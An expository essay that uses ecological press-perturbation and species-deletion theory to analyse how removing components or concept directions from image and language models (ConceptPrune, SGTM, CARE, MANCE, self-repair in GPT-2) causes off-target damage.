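Suppose that an owl population, held at density 1, eats voles with strength $p_1$ and mice with strength $p_2$. Voles and mice also compete. An extra vole slows the growth of the mice half as much as an extra mouse would, and the same holds the other way round. The community matrix for the two prey species and its negative inverse are

$$J=-\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad -J^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

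Removing the owls raises the growth rates by $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the populations change by

$$\Delta_{\text{voles}}=\frac{p_1-0.5\,p_2}{0.75},\qquad \Delta_{\text{mice}}=\frac{p_2-0.5\,p_1}{0.75}.$$

If the owls eat both species heavily, with $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0.8$, removing the owls increases voles by 0.8 and mice by 0.4. If they eat few mice, with $p_2=0.3$, voles increase by 1.13 and mice fall by about 0.27. The mice decline despite losing a predator because the voles gain more from its absence. Paine's starfish protected some species from mussels in the same way.

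Adding up chains of effects gives the same figure for mice. The loss of the owls directly raises the mice's growth rate by 0.3, and the voles' gain of 1 lowers it by 0.5, leaving −0.2. The change in mice then affects the voles, which affect the mice again, and each round trip adds a quarter of the previous amount. The total is $-0.2\times(1+0.25+0.0625+\dots)$, or −0.27.

Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, use this sum to measure how far effects travel. They divide each interaction by the affected species' self-limitation and collect the results in a matrix $A$, for which

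$$(I-A)^{-1}=I+A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

Here $I$ stands for the direct impact of the press, $A$ for effects that pass along one link, $A^2$ for effects that pass along two, and so on. The sum converges only if the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$, written $\phi$, is below 1. For the voles and mice, $\phi$ is 0.5. A community with a larger $\phi$ can still be stable and have net effects, but those effects can't be explained as a sum of ever longer and weaker chains. Zelnik and colleagues removed species from simulated communities assembled from pools of 50. At low $\phi$, the removal mostly harmed species that interacted with the missing one. As $\phi$ grew, distant species came to be harmed as much as close ones, and early responses predicted final ones less well.

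Removing a species completely is a larger change than this calculation covers. The calculation is exact for complete removal in the owl example because all the relationships there are straight lines, but only while both prey species survive. If the mice started at a density of 0.2, the formula would predict a final density of −0.07. The mice would actually die out, and further changes in vole numbers could not affect them. Real relationships are also curved, because a predator can eat only so much however plentiful its prey, and it may switch to other prey when one runs short. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, therefore limit the formula to reasonably small disturbances.

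### How measurement errors reverse the answer

Suppose an ecologist knows that $p_1$ is 1 but knows only that $p_2$ is between 0.1 and 1. The predicted change in mice then ranges from −0.53 to +0.67, so the ecologist cannot say whether removing the owls would help or harm the mice. The predicted change in voles also varies, from +1.27 to +0.67, but it is an increase across the whole range.

Yodzis (1988), in *The indeterminacy of ecological interactions as perceived through perturbation experiments*, found this problem throughout food webs. When he assumed that interaction strengths were known only to within an order of magnitude, the long-term outcomes of presses were highly indeterminate, often even in direction. In an experiment, two plots with slightly different interaction strengths could therefore respond in opposite directions to the same removal, and their average would then look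 like no effect.

Errors in the inputs change the predictions more when species compete closely. If voles and mice suppressed each other with strength 0.95 instead of 0.5, the divisor in the formulas would shrink from 0.75 to 0.0975. An error of 0.1 in $p_2$ would then change the prediction for mice by about 1.0 instead of 0.13.

Later simulations suggest that responses are hard to predict even in small food webs. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) found that with only about 25 pairwise interactions, reliable predictions already required very good estimates of interaction strength. Even poor estimates, however, gave more certainty on average than knowing only whether each effect was positive or negative. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics in Response to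 Extinction*, Rockow (2021) tested the effect of misjudging one interaction at a time in variants of a simulated ten-species web. In the worst case, a single error reversed about 40% of the predicted directions.

Some properties of the whole community are easier to predict. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* reports that order-of-magnitude estimates of interaction strengths are enough to predict whether a community will return to its steady state after a small disturbance, and whether the disturbance will grow before it fades. These predictions would be little help to a developer who needs to know how a removal affects a particular concept, such as "donkey".

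### Which predictions can be trusted

*Relevance of community structure in assessing indeterminacy of ecological predictions* (Dambacher, Li and Rossignol, 2002) separates safe predictions from unsafe ones using only the signs of the interactions. Each net effect is a sum with one term for each route from the disturbed species to the responding one. Each term also includes the feedback loops among the species off that route. The ecologist counts the positive and negative terms and divides the difference by the total. A score of 1 means that all terms agree, and a score of 0 means that they balance. For the mice, one term is positive (fewer owls) and one is negative (more voles), so the score is 0 and the direction depends entirely on the strengths of the interactions. If three of four terms had agreed, the score would have been 0.5. The score ignores the strength of each route, so one strong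 route can still outweigh three weak ones.

In some networks, the signs of the interactions are enough to determine the sign of every response. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) shows that this is true when every loop between species contains an even number of negative links, as it does if all species benefit one another. Food webs rarely meet this condition, because prey benefit predators and predators harm prey, which makes a loop with one negative link. For other networks, the paper provides a computer test. The user gives a range for each interaction strength, and the program checks the combinations of extreme values. If a response has the same sign in all of them, it has that sign everywhere within the ranges. For the owls, with only $p_2$ uncertain, this means trying 0.1 and 1, as above.

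A third remedy is to measure more carefully the species that most affect the accuracy of predictions. Aufderheide and colleagues found that errors about some species spoil predictions far more than errors about others. In their model food webs, the most valuable measurements were the death and predation rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets. They also compared a calculation with what happened after the predatory peacock bass arrived in Gatun Lake, Panama. Using rough parameters based on body size, they got the direction of change right for nine of twelve groups of organisms.

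Basic ecological reasoning would have produced most of the nine correct predictions out of twelve, since the bass's prey declined and whatever the prey had been eating increased. The calculation also made two surprising predictions, that black terns and a group of small fish would benefit, and both were wrong. The third miss was the one surprising change that did occur, an increase in the blackbelt cichlid. On this evidence, a model with rough parameters fails on exactly the indirect effects one would want it to predict. Aufderheide and colleagues attribute the failures to the rough parameters, which is plausible, but results from one lake cannot confirm it.

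In *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009) had better data from nine unusually well-measured webs, one from a Scottish estuary, one from an English stream and seven from soils. They inverted the matrix for each web and found that the predator's net effect on its prey was positive in about 40% of predator–prey pairs, ranging from 22% to 46% between webs. These reversals mostly involved prey on which the predator had only a weak direct effect, like the mice in the second version of the owl example.

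However, the researchers calculated the 40% without disturbing any of the nine communities, and they had to estimate some quantities, including how strongly each species limits itself. They note that indirect effects also accounted for about 40% of the changes in an earlier review of experiments on 23 rocky shores. But that figure is the share of observed change that was indirect, which is a different quantity, so the match is weak support at best.

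Montoya and colleagues also found that a small press on a species with few feeding links usually had larger net effects than one on a species with many. They suggest that effects travelling along the many routes from a well-connected species tend to cancel one another. In simulations of complete removal, by contrast, removing well-connected species has the larger effects.

### Deleting species from simulated food webs

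Solé and Montoya (2000), in *Complexity and Fragility in Ecological Networks*, took maps of who eats whom in three large food webs and deleted species one after another, either at random or starting with the best connected. They recorded the share of species they had to delete before the web broke into many small pieces:

| Food web | Species or groups | Random deletion (estimated) | Best connected first |
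|---|---|---|---|
| Ythan estuary | 134 | 94% | 29% |
| Silwood Park | 154 | 93% | 10% |
| Little Rock Lake | 182 | 97% | 23% |

At Silwood Park, deleting only 7% of species in order of their number of connections brought the rate of further extinctions to one half. Similarly, removing 90 selected neurons from Llama ruined scores that removing 90 random ones barely affected, although Ji and colleagues did not select the neurons by counting connections.

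The maps contain no population sizes and treat all links as equal. A species counts as extinct only when it has lost all its links, so the simulations leave out extinctions caused by a competitor's growth. In the simulations, a predator also cannot make up for lost prey by eating more of another species. The results show which species keep the network connected, but not the other effects of removing a species.

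Quince, Higgs and McKane (2004), in *Deleting species from model food webs*, included those processes. They evolved 400 artificial webs, averaging 64 species each, in which predators shift their effort as prey become scarce. They then deleted each species in turn, 25,531 in all, restoring the web after each deletion. A deletion caused 1.4 further extinctions on average and 17 at most, and no web came close to collapse. In one typical web, 34 of the 61 species could disappear without causing another extinction. These results fit the field studies in which most effects were close to zero and a few were strong.

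The deleted species' predators were the most likely to go extinct, at 23%, compared with 2% for an average species. The deleted species' prey also faced an above-average risk, at 4%, probably because a competitor was now free to crowd them out. Predators were adaptable, and their risk of extinction reached 10% only when the deleted species had supplied about 65% of their diet.

The best-connected species caused the most extinctions here too, so the earlier result holds even when population dynamics are included. The result probably differs from that for small presses because thinning out a common prey species lets its predators compensate, while deleting it can leave some of them with nothing to eat. Ranking a model's components by the effect of a small change could likewise give a different order from ranking them by the effect of complete removal.

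Quince and colleagues also tested a forecast that needs no simulation. Let $f_{ij}$ be the share of species $i$'s diet that comes directly from species $j$. Adding up all chains of feeding gives

$$F=f+f^2+f^3+\dots=(I-f)^{-1}f ,$$

and the sum of column $j$ of $F$ gives a keystone index, roughly the number of species that depend on $j$ for food, directly or through others. For species at the bottom of the web, the index correlated very well with the number of further extinctions. A matching index for top predators did less well, and simply counting a species' links worked better for effects that run down the web. Forecasting which webs were fragile was harder still. Webs with more duplicate species, meaning species with the same predators and prey as another, were somewhat more robust, but five structural properties together explained only 8% of the variation.

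Removing another species can sometimes stop a cascade of extinctions. *Rescuing ecosystems from extinction cascades through compensatory perturbations* (Sahasrabudhe and Motter, 2011) describes an 11-species food web in which deleting one plant-like species at the bottom eventually kills two predators. Deleting a particular fourth species soon afterwards saves both predators, although it neither eats nor is eaten by any of the other three. In another simulated web, one deletion led to nine extinctions, but removing one of the nine early saved the other eight. Across the paper's model webs, more than 74% of the further extinctions resulted from population changes rather than a complete loss of food sources, so they were preventable in principle.

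Managers on Santa Cruz Island, California, used similar models to decide the order of two removals. Introduced pigs had attracted golden eagles, which were also killing the island's rare foxes. The managers captured the eagles first and then killed the pigs. The simulated rescues, however, relied on exact knowledge of the model's equations, and anyone looking for a rescue in a real community faces the uncertainty that Yodzis described. The search is easier in a neural network because it can be copied, and a developer could test on a copy whether a second ablation repairs some of the damage caused by the first.

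### The same calculation in a neural network

The application to neural networks that follows is a derivation made here, not a published result. Give the model one prompt and list its components in the order in which they run, with the output scores at the end. For simplicity, treat each component's output as a single number. Let $B_{ij}$ be the direct effect of component $j$ on component $i$: the change in $i$'s output per small unit of change in $j$'s, with everything else held fixed. If an experimenter imposes changes $u$, the resulting changes $\delta$ satisfy

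$$\delta=u+B\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=(I-B)^{-1}u=(I+B+B^2+\dots+B^{L-1})\,u ,$$

where $L$ is the number of successive stages. This is the ecologists' sum over chains, except that it ends. A component can affect only later stages, so no chain returns to its starting point and $B^L=0$. A language model with 32 layers, each an attention stage followed by a feed-forward stage, has 65 stages counting the output, so no chain has more than 64 links.

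The ecological measure $\phi$ is zero for a single pass through a network, where influence runs only one way. Zelnik and colleagues found that $\phi$ is also unusually low in hierarchical communities, where influence runs mostly one way. In a single pass, the divisor that made close competitors hard to predict is always 1, although large coefficients can still multiply along a chain.

For example, suppose head A directly adds 10 points to the logit for "horse". It also lowers the output of a later head, B, by half a unit, and each unit of B's output adds 8 points to "horse". Ablating A removes 10 points directly and restores 4 through B, so the logit falls by 6, with the same 40% compensation as in the earlier example. The effect on "donkey" could go in either direction, depending on the strengths of the interactions, as with the mice. If A directly adds 3 points to "donkey" and B adds 8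 per unit, ablating A raises the logit by 1. If B adds only 2 per unit, the logit falls by 2.

Unlike an ecologist, a developer can measure all of these strengths by changing one component slightly while freezing the others, so the uncertainty about strengths that troubled Yodzis largely disappears. Researchers have already measured some such couplings in language models. Measuring every pair of neurons separately would be impractical in a large model, but it is also unnecessary, because a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the total effect that a small change in each component would have on one chosen score. The developer can find the exact effect of any one removal by ablating the component and running the model, but the calculation is useful for screening thousands of candidates.

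The remaining difficulty is that the coefficients in $B$ hold for small changes on one prompt, whereas an ablation removes a component's whole output. For example, a neuron might output its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is −0.1, a small change has no effect on its output, so its coefficients are zero. But if an earlier component was contributing −0.5 to that input, ablating that component raises the input to 0.4 and switches the neuron on. The linear calculation would miss this response, which could be the one that compensates for the loss or harms a neighbour concept.

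Running a model repeatedly adds to the error. In an image model, counting a component separately at each denoising step keeps $B$ free of loops but makes the chains of interactions about fifty times longer. A language model chooses a word at the end of each pass and takes it as input in the next. If "horse" scores 0.1 points higher than "donkey", a change of 0.2 points can switch the word, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different beginning.

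Later training changes the weights, which changes $B$. A matrix measured before the erasure could help forecast the immediate damage, but it has no term for how training would rebuild the concept.

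## Experiments that remove components from image and language models

Researchers who remove parts of a network rarely calculate the consequences first. They score each component by how strongly it seems to carry the target concept, switch off the highest-scoring ones, and then test the model. Most of these experiments greatly reduce the target concept. How much they reveal about off-target damage depends on what else the researchers tested.

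### Switching off the trees in a GAN

The approach began with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, without a prompt or repeated denoising. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues searched a GAN for units that correspond to the objects people see in its pictures. Each unit is a component that produces a map of activity across the picture. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the same work, describes the network as a Progressive GAN that generated scenes.

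To find the units for trees, the researchers compared each unit's map with the areas of the generated pictures that contained trees. A good match shows only that a unit is active where trees appear, so they then forced the matching units off and on and compared the amount of tree in the two pictures. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), they measured the units' causal effect by averaging this difference over many pictures and locations.

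A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts of objects in the layer with the most matches. Removing the tree units affected the trees and left other objects intact. Where a tree had stood in front of a building, the network drew the part of the building behind it. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would have counted the newly drawn part of the building as damage, although it is the desired result. The evidence that other objects survived consists of example pictures, so it does not give a rate of off-target damage. Bau and colleagues also ablated units that caused visible flaws, and the resulting pictures looked markedly better.

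### ConceptPrune

Erasure research later moved to diffusion models, where a component acts at every denoising step. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) finds and removes the parts of Stable Diffusion that carry a concept, using a method adapted from one for shrinking language models.

To erase "horse" in this way, a developer would write pairs of prompts such as "a horse in a park" and "a park", and run the model on both from the same random noise. The method records the activity of the neurons in the U-Net's 16 feed-forward blocks. Each neuron passes its activity on through a set of weights, one for each number in the block's output. The score of a weight is

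$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j\rVert ,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert h_j\rVert$ is the size of the neuron's activity over all the prompts (the square root of the sum of squares). A weight of 0.5 from a neuron with activity 10 scores 5.

The method selects a weight if it ranks in the top 2% for its output on the horse prompts and also scores higher on those prompts than on the plain ones. It repeats the selection at each of the first ten denoising steps, pools the results, and sets the selected weights to zero for the whole run. This removes less than 3% of the weights in the affected matrices, or about 0.12% of the model. The method removes individual connections, although the paper uses the term "skilled neurons".

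The comparison with the plain prompts tests only whether neuron $j$ is more active when the prompt mentions a horse, because the same $|W_{ij}|$ appears in both scores and cancels out. A neuron whose activity rises from 9.9 to 10 passes, just like one that rises from 1 to 10. The plain prompts also contain no animal, so a neuron that helps to draw hooves or manes would pass too, and erasing horses would probably damage images of donkeys. Similarly, when Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, a few related breeds also disappeared, though the paper gives no count.

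The main test on objects used ten classes from a standard image collection, with 500 pictures per class and an automatic classifier. After a class was erased, the classifier recognised it in an average of 1.7% of its pictures and recognised the other nine classes in 85.9% of theirs. The figures for Unified Concept Editing were 2.7% and 80.2%. The comparison lists no score for the unedited model, so it ranks the methods but does not show how much damage each one did. The classes are also dissimilar, and include a fish, a church, a parachute, a golf ball and a chainsaw. The springer is the only dog among them, so the average does not reflect the loss of the other breeds.

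The 2024 preprint by Chavhan and colleagues reported 80.4% for the other classes, about the same as Unified Concept Editing. When the springer class was erased, the figure for the other classes was 93.7% in the preprint but 80.1% in the published paper. A likely reason for the difference is that the researchers, who had worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, reran the test on version 1.4. If so, off-target damage can vary by more than ten percentage points between two closely related versions of one model.

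For artists' styles, Chavhan and colleagues also measured general picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. On captions of everyday scenes, FID rose from 14.5 for the original model to 16.9 after an erasure, averaged over five artists. The score for how well pictures matched their captions fell from 31.3 to 29.9. Unified Concept Editing did better on both measures, at 15.7 and 31.3, which contradicts the paper's claim that its own method preserves general ability better. The researchers chose the 2% threshold partly by its effect on prompts from the same collection of captions, so these figures may slightly understate the damage.

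An experiment on gender in the preprint gives a more direct sign of shared components. Removing the weights that the method linked to "male" or "female" reversed the person's gender in about 87% of cases, but sometimes the person vanished from the picture.

### Neurons and connections in language models

In language models, early removals targeted broad abilities rather than single concepts. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write computer code while keeping the ability to predict ordinary text. They scored each neuron $n$ by a ratio,

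$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{\text{average absolute activity on code}}{\text{average absolute activity on other text}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Unlike the comparison in ConceptPrune, this score reflects how much more active a neuron is on the target. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the top 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores on the damaged model, and repeated this until none were left. Recalculating, which allows for compensation by other parts, gave slightly better results than removing everything in one go.

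When Meta's OPT-6.7B had lost 20% of its accuracy on general text, it had lost about 80% on code. When the loss on general text was 5%, the loss on code was only about 35%. Selecting which neurons to prune clearly helped, but no amount of pruning removed coding ability and left everything else intact. Closely related abilities were harder to separate, so removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned neurons at random as a baseline, which few later experiments did.

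The type of component removed also mattered. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points when the researchers removed feed-forward neurons and 28.4 points when they removed neurons inside the attention heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6 points. Overall, abilities were hardest to separate in Pythia. This surprised the researchers because Pythia was the only family trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training. They had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate by spreading each one over more components.

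Removing a neuron or attention head removes its output from every later component that uses it. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, cut individual connections instead. They described GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as 158 nodes (the input, the output, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks) with 11,611 connections between them. Cutting a connection stops one node's output from reaching one later node, while the other later nodes still receive it.

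To choose which connections to cut, they gave each one an adjustable value between 0 and 1 and trained only those values. The training raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) on toxic posts from the internet forum 4chan, kept the loss low on ordinary web text, and penalised cuts. Rounding the values at the end left 12 connections to cut. On the prompts to which the original model had responded most offensively, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Loss on ordinary text rose only slightly, from 4.264 to 4.280.

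Fine-tuning towards the same goal removed far more of the toxicity, lowering the score to 0.008, and its loss on ordinary text was slightly lower than the original model's. Li and colleagues then tested ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. The loss there was 4.617 in the original model, 4.623 after the 12 cuts and 7.402 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had looked better than the cuts on the earlier measures, which did not show that it had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage.

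*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, a later method that removes parts of neurons. It uses a second network to split each feed-forward neuron's output vector into simpler features, then removes the features tied to the target from the model's weights and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the target fell to as little as 7.7%, and specificity (how well other knowledge survived) improved by up to 31% compared with rival methods. Both figures are best cases, so a developer should not expect them for a typical concept.

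### Training a part to be deleted

All of these methods search for a concept after the model has been trained. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which sets the concept's location before training. It reserves a small set of weights for the target knowledge, steers that knowledge into them during training, and deletes those weights at the end.

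Their main experiment trained a language model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and then removed biology. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. An automatic classifier sorted the articles, and training followed different rules for each group:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network runs | Only the reserved weights change |
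| A random 10% of the remaining text | The reserved weights are zero | Only the other weights change |
| The rest | The whole network runs | All weights change |

Under the rule for biology, the rest of the network learns nothing from labelled biology articles. The rule for the 10% sample trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later disrupts it less. The ordinary rule covers text that may contain some unlabelled biology, such as an article on medicine.

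Unlabelled target text tends to go to the reserved weights without being forced there. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, new Spanish text produces its strongest corrections there.

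To express the cost, the researchers asked how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one that also lacked medicine, chemistry and the environment:

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
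| Biology filtered out | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Related subjects filtered out too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the saved compute went to training them on more general text. The 5% figure for SGTM appears as 6% elsewhere in the paper.

The middle column shows results for a reference model that never trained on the target articles, a comparison the other experiments lack. That model was 7% worse on related subjects, so some loss there is an expected result of lacking biology knowledge rather than damage. Some of the additional loss under SGTM is not damage either, because articles on medicine contain biology that the filtered model could learn and SGTM partly suppressed. The experiment cannot separate that suppression from unwanted harm to medicine and chemistry.

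The 99% also overstates the effect of the deletion itself. Before deletion, the model was already only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. The small reserved part had never learned the subject well, so this form of SGTM mostly prevented learning. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer restrictions, came closer to true removal but erased less, with a biology penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards.

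Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biology by fine-tuning them on equal parts of biology and other text. For comparison, they included a model treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal representations of the target. The RMU model recovered its original level of biology knowledge within 50 steps. The SGTM model took 350 steps, the same as the model trained with biology and related subjects filtered out, and the model with only biology filtered out took 325. Relearning biology after SGTM therefore took about as many steps as learning it for the first time.

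A weaker model might also relearn slowly, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched that of the SGTM model. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles. However, its biology improved faster at the start, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only lightly suppressed. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the results are based on loss rather than answers to questions. Developers also cannot apply SGTM to a model they have already trained.

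### Removing a direction

A concept may also correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to particular neurons. To remove it, one subtracts from each activation vector $v$ the part that points along the target's direction $t$:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t .$$

Suppose, for illustration, that activations have only two dimensions. The horizontal axis stands for what hoofed animals have in common, and the vertical axis for what is peculiar to horses. Let "horse" be $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and "donkey" $(1,\,0)$. Removing the horse direction turns "horse" into $(0,\,0)$, as intended. For "donkey", the overlap with "horse" is 0.8, so the result is

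$$(1,\,0)-0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6)=(0.36,\,-0.48).$$

The donkey vector is now 40% shorter and points in a different direction. All of the damage comes from the axis that the two animals share.

Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure (CARE), the method that *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* introduces, changes the direction to be removed. The developer picks a few concepts to protect, called anchors, and the method calculates

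$$d=\left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t ,$$

where the $M$ rows of $B$ are the anchors' vectors and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the developer sets. It then removes $d$ instead of $t$. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ along which the anchors are strong. With "donkey" as the only anchor and $\gamma=0.5$, the horse direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$ becomes $(0.53,\,1.2)$, which leans heavily towards what is peculiar to horses. The setting of $\gamma$ decides how much of each vector survives:

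| $\gamma$ | Length of "horse" left | Length of "donkey" left |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain projection) | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 91% |
| Close to zero | 80% | 100% |

In the last row the removed direction is exactly vertical. The paper proves that in this limit any vector built from the anchors stays unchanged. But "horse" becomes $(0.8,\,0)$, which is still a strong signal for a hoofed animal. No choice of $\gamma$ gives both 0% and 100%, because the two concepts overlap.

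In Stable Diffusion, CARE edits the value vectors that carry words into the picture. A gate weakens the edit for words unlike the target, so "castle" would be almost untouched. AdaVD, an earlier method, uses the plain projection with the same gate. Erasing the actor Bruce Lee lowered the score for how well his pictures matched their prompts from 30.77 in the original model to 20.67 with AdaVD and 18.42 with CARE. CARE also changed pictures of other actors less. The shift, measured by FID, was 5.89 for Tom Cruise, compared with 13.11 under AdaVD, and 3.29 for Marilyn Monroe, compared with 6.68.

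CARE did not improve every result. When the target was Melania Trump, pictures of Anne Hathaway changed slightly more under CARE (6.85 against 6.52). When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were both targets, CARE erased Mickey less completely, with a prompt-match score of 22.55 compared with 19.93 under AdaVD.

In the paper's appendix, removing Snoopy alone with CARE lowered the score for how well pictures of SpongeBob match their prompts from 27.30 to 22.74, about half the drop for Snoopy himself. AdaVD left the SpongeBob score at 27.25. The main results show only the FID for SpongeBob, which favours CARE. However, the appendix also has a SpongeBob score of 27.24 after CARE removed Snoopy and Mickey together. It would be strange for a larger removal to do less harm, so one of the scores may be an error. Until this is resolved, the evidence that CARE spares other cartoon characters is weaker than the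 main results suggest.

The choice of anchors also limits the method. In a test with Bruce Lee as the target, closely related anchors weakened the erasure (a match of 22.88 instead of 17.19) and protected Tom Cruise less well. Adding donkeys and mules to the anchor list may therefore not be enough to save "donkey".

### Staying close to natural activations

CARE needs a list of concepts to protect, while *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is meant to protect concepts without such a list. It assumes that real inputs produce activations in only a small, structured region of activation space, called a manifold. An edit that pushes an activation out of this region may scramble other information, so the method keeps edited activations inside it.

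Their method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the target concept from the activations. The probe's gradient $u$ gives the direction in which its answer changes fastest. For each activation, the method then finds the nearest activations from real inputs and works out the directions in which these neighbours vary. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, and the neighbours' spread along each as $\sigma$, the permitted direction is

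$$d=B\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,B^{\top}u .$$

This drops any part of the gradient along which real activations do not vary, and gives more weight to directions in which they vary a lot. The method removes some of the activation's component along $d$, moving the activation by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. It repeats the process, retraining the probe every eight rounds in case the concept is still readable in some other way.

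Avitan and colleagues measured leakage, the number of percentage points by which a newly trained probe's accuracy still exceeds that of always guessing the most common answer. They tested 13 language models with gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as targets. Each target had one control concept that the edit was meant to preserve, such as profession when the target was gender. When accuracy on the control fell by at most one point, LEACE, an established linear method, left an average of 19.1 points of leakage. Applying MANCE afterwards reduced this to 1.5 points.

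To test whether the manifold was responsible, the researchers built a version that followed the full gradient. Within the one-point limit, it left 5.7 points of leakage and produced an acceptable edit in only 20 of 39 settings, compared with 1.6 points and 33 settings for the corresponding MANCE version. The full-gradient version also used one fixed step size, while MANCE limits the step separately for each activation. The experiment therefore shows that MANCE's steps work better than full-gradient steps of similar average size, but not how much of the gain comes from the manifold.

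Another test used 40 facial attributes in photographs, such as wearing lipstick. When the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, the strongest version of MANCE stayed within one point of damage for 39 of the 40 targets. With the five most correlated attributes as controls, it did so for only 19. A developer can calculate these correlations before removing anything, so they might help forecast the damage.

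These measurements come from probes on edited activations, not from text or images that an edited model generated. They show that a probe can no longer detect the concept, but not that a model can no longer use it. Avitan and colleagues also acknowledge that their damage figures cover only the controls they listed.

### Off-target tests and random controls

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers who designed the removal also chose the tests for off-target damage, and their choice can hide much of it. The 12 cuts in GPT-2 raised the average loss on web text by only 0.016, but a rise of 1.6 on a topic that makes up 1% of the text, with no change elsewhere, would give the same average. When researchers tested subjects closely related to the target, as with Python or medicine, they generally found more damage than on distant subjects. Independent benchmarks now apply the same tests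 to many methods, so the designers don't choose the tests, but an average can still hide damage to a small topic.

Matched random removals are also rare. Neither ConceptPrune nor the GPT-2 experiment compares its result with that of removing an equal number of randomly chosen connections. Without that comparison, low off-target damage could mean either that the method chose the right connections or that it removed so few that almost any choice would have been harmless. The second explanation is quite plausible, given how little Llama lost when Ji and colleagues removed 90 random neurons.

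Many randomly chosen components are almost inactive, so removing an equal number of them is not a fair comparison. A stricter control would remove components that are as active as the horse components but have no particular link to horses. If this harmed "donkey" as much as removing the horse components does, the damage would reflect the amount of activity lost. If it did much less harm, the damage would come from what horses and donkeys share, and a better selection score could avoid only part of it.

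## How the rest of a trained model responds at once to a removal

When a developer switches off part of a language model, every later part receives a changed input in the same run, and some may compensate for the loss. This self-repair matters for erasure because a component that carries a concept can look unimportant when a researcher ablates it alone.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablate a component and compare the change in the logit for the correct next word with the change in the component's direct effect on it. Self-repair is the gap between the two:

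$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

The earlier head directly added 10 points to the "horse" logit, but ablating it lowered the logit by only 6, so self-repair is −6 − (−10) = 4. If the logit had fallen by 12, self-repair would be −2, meaning that later components worked less well without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and leave it aside, but it matters as much as self-repair for studying off-target damage.

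### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small. In 2022 Wang and colleagues worked out how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the team ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to contribute more. The team called these other heads backup name movers.

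Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and measured how much each group of heads directly added to the margin, the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name:

| | Intact model | Three name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin (including other components) | 2.57 | 2.29 |

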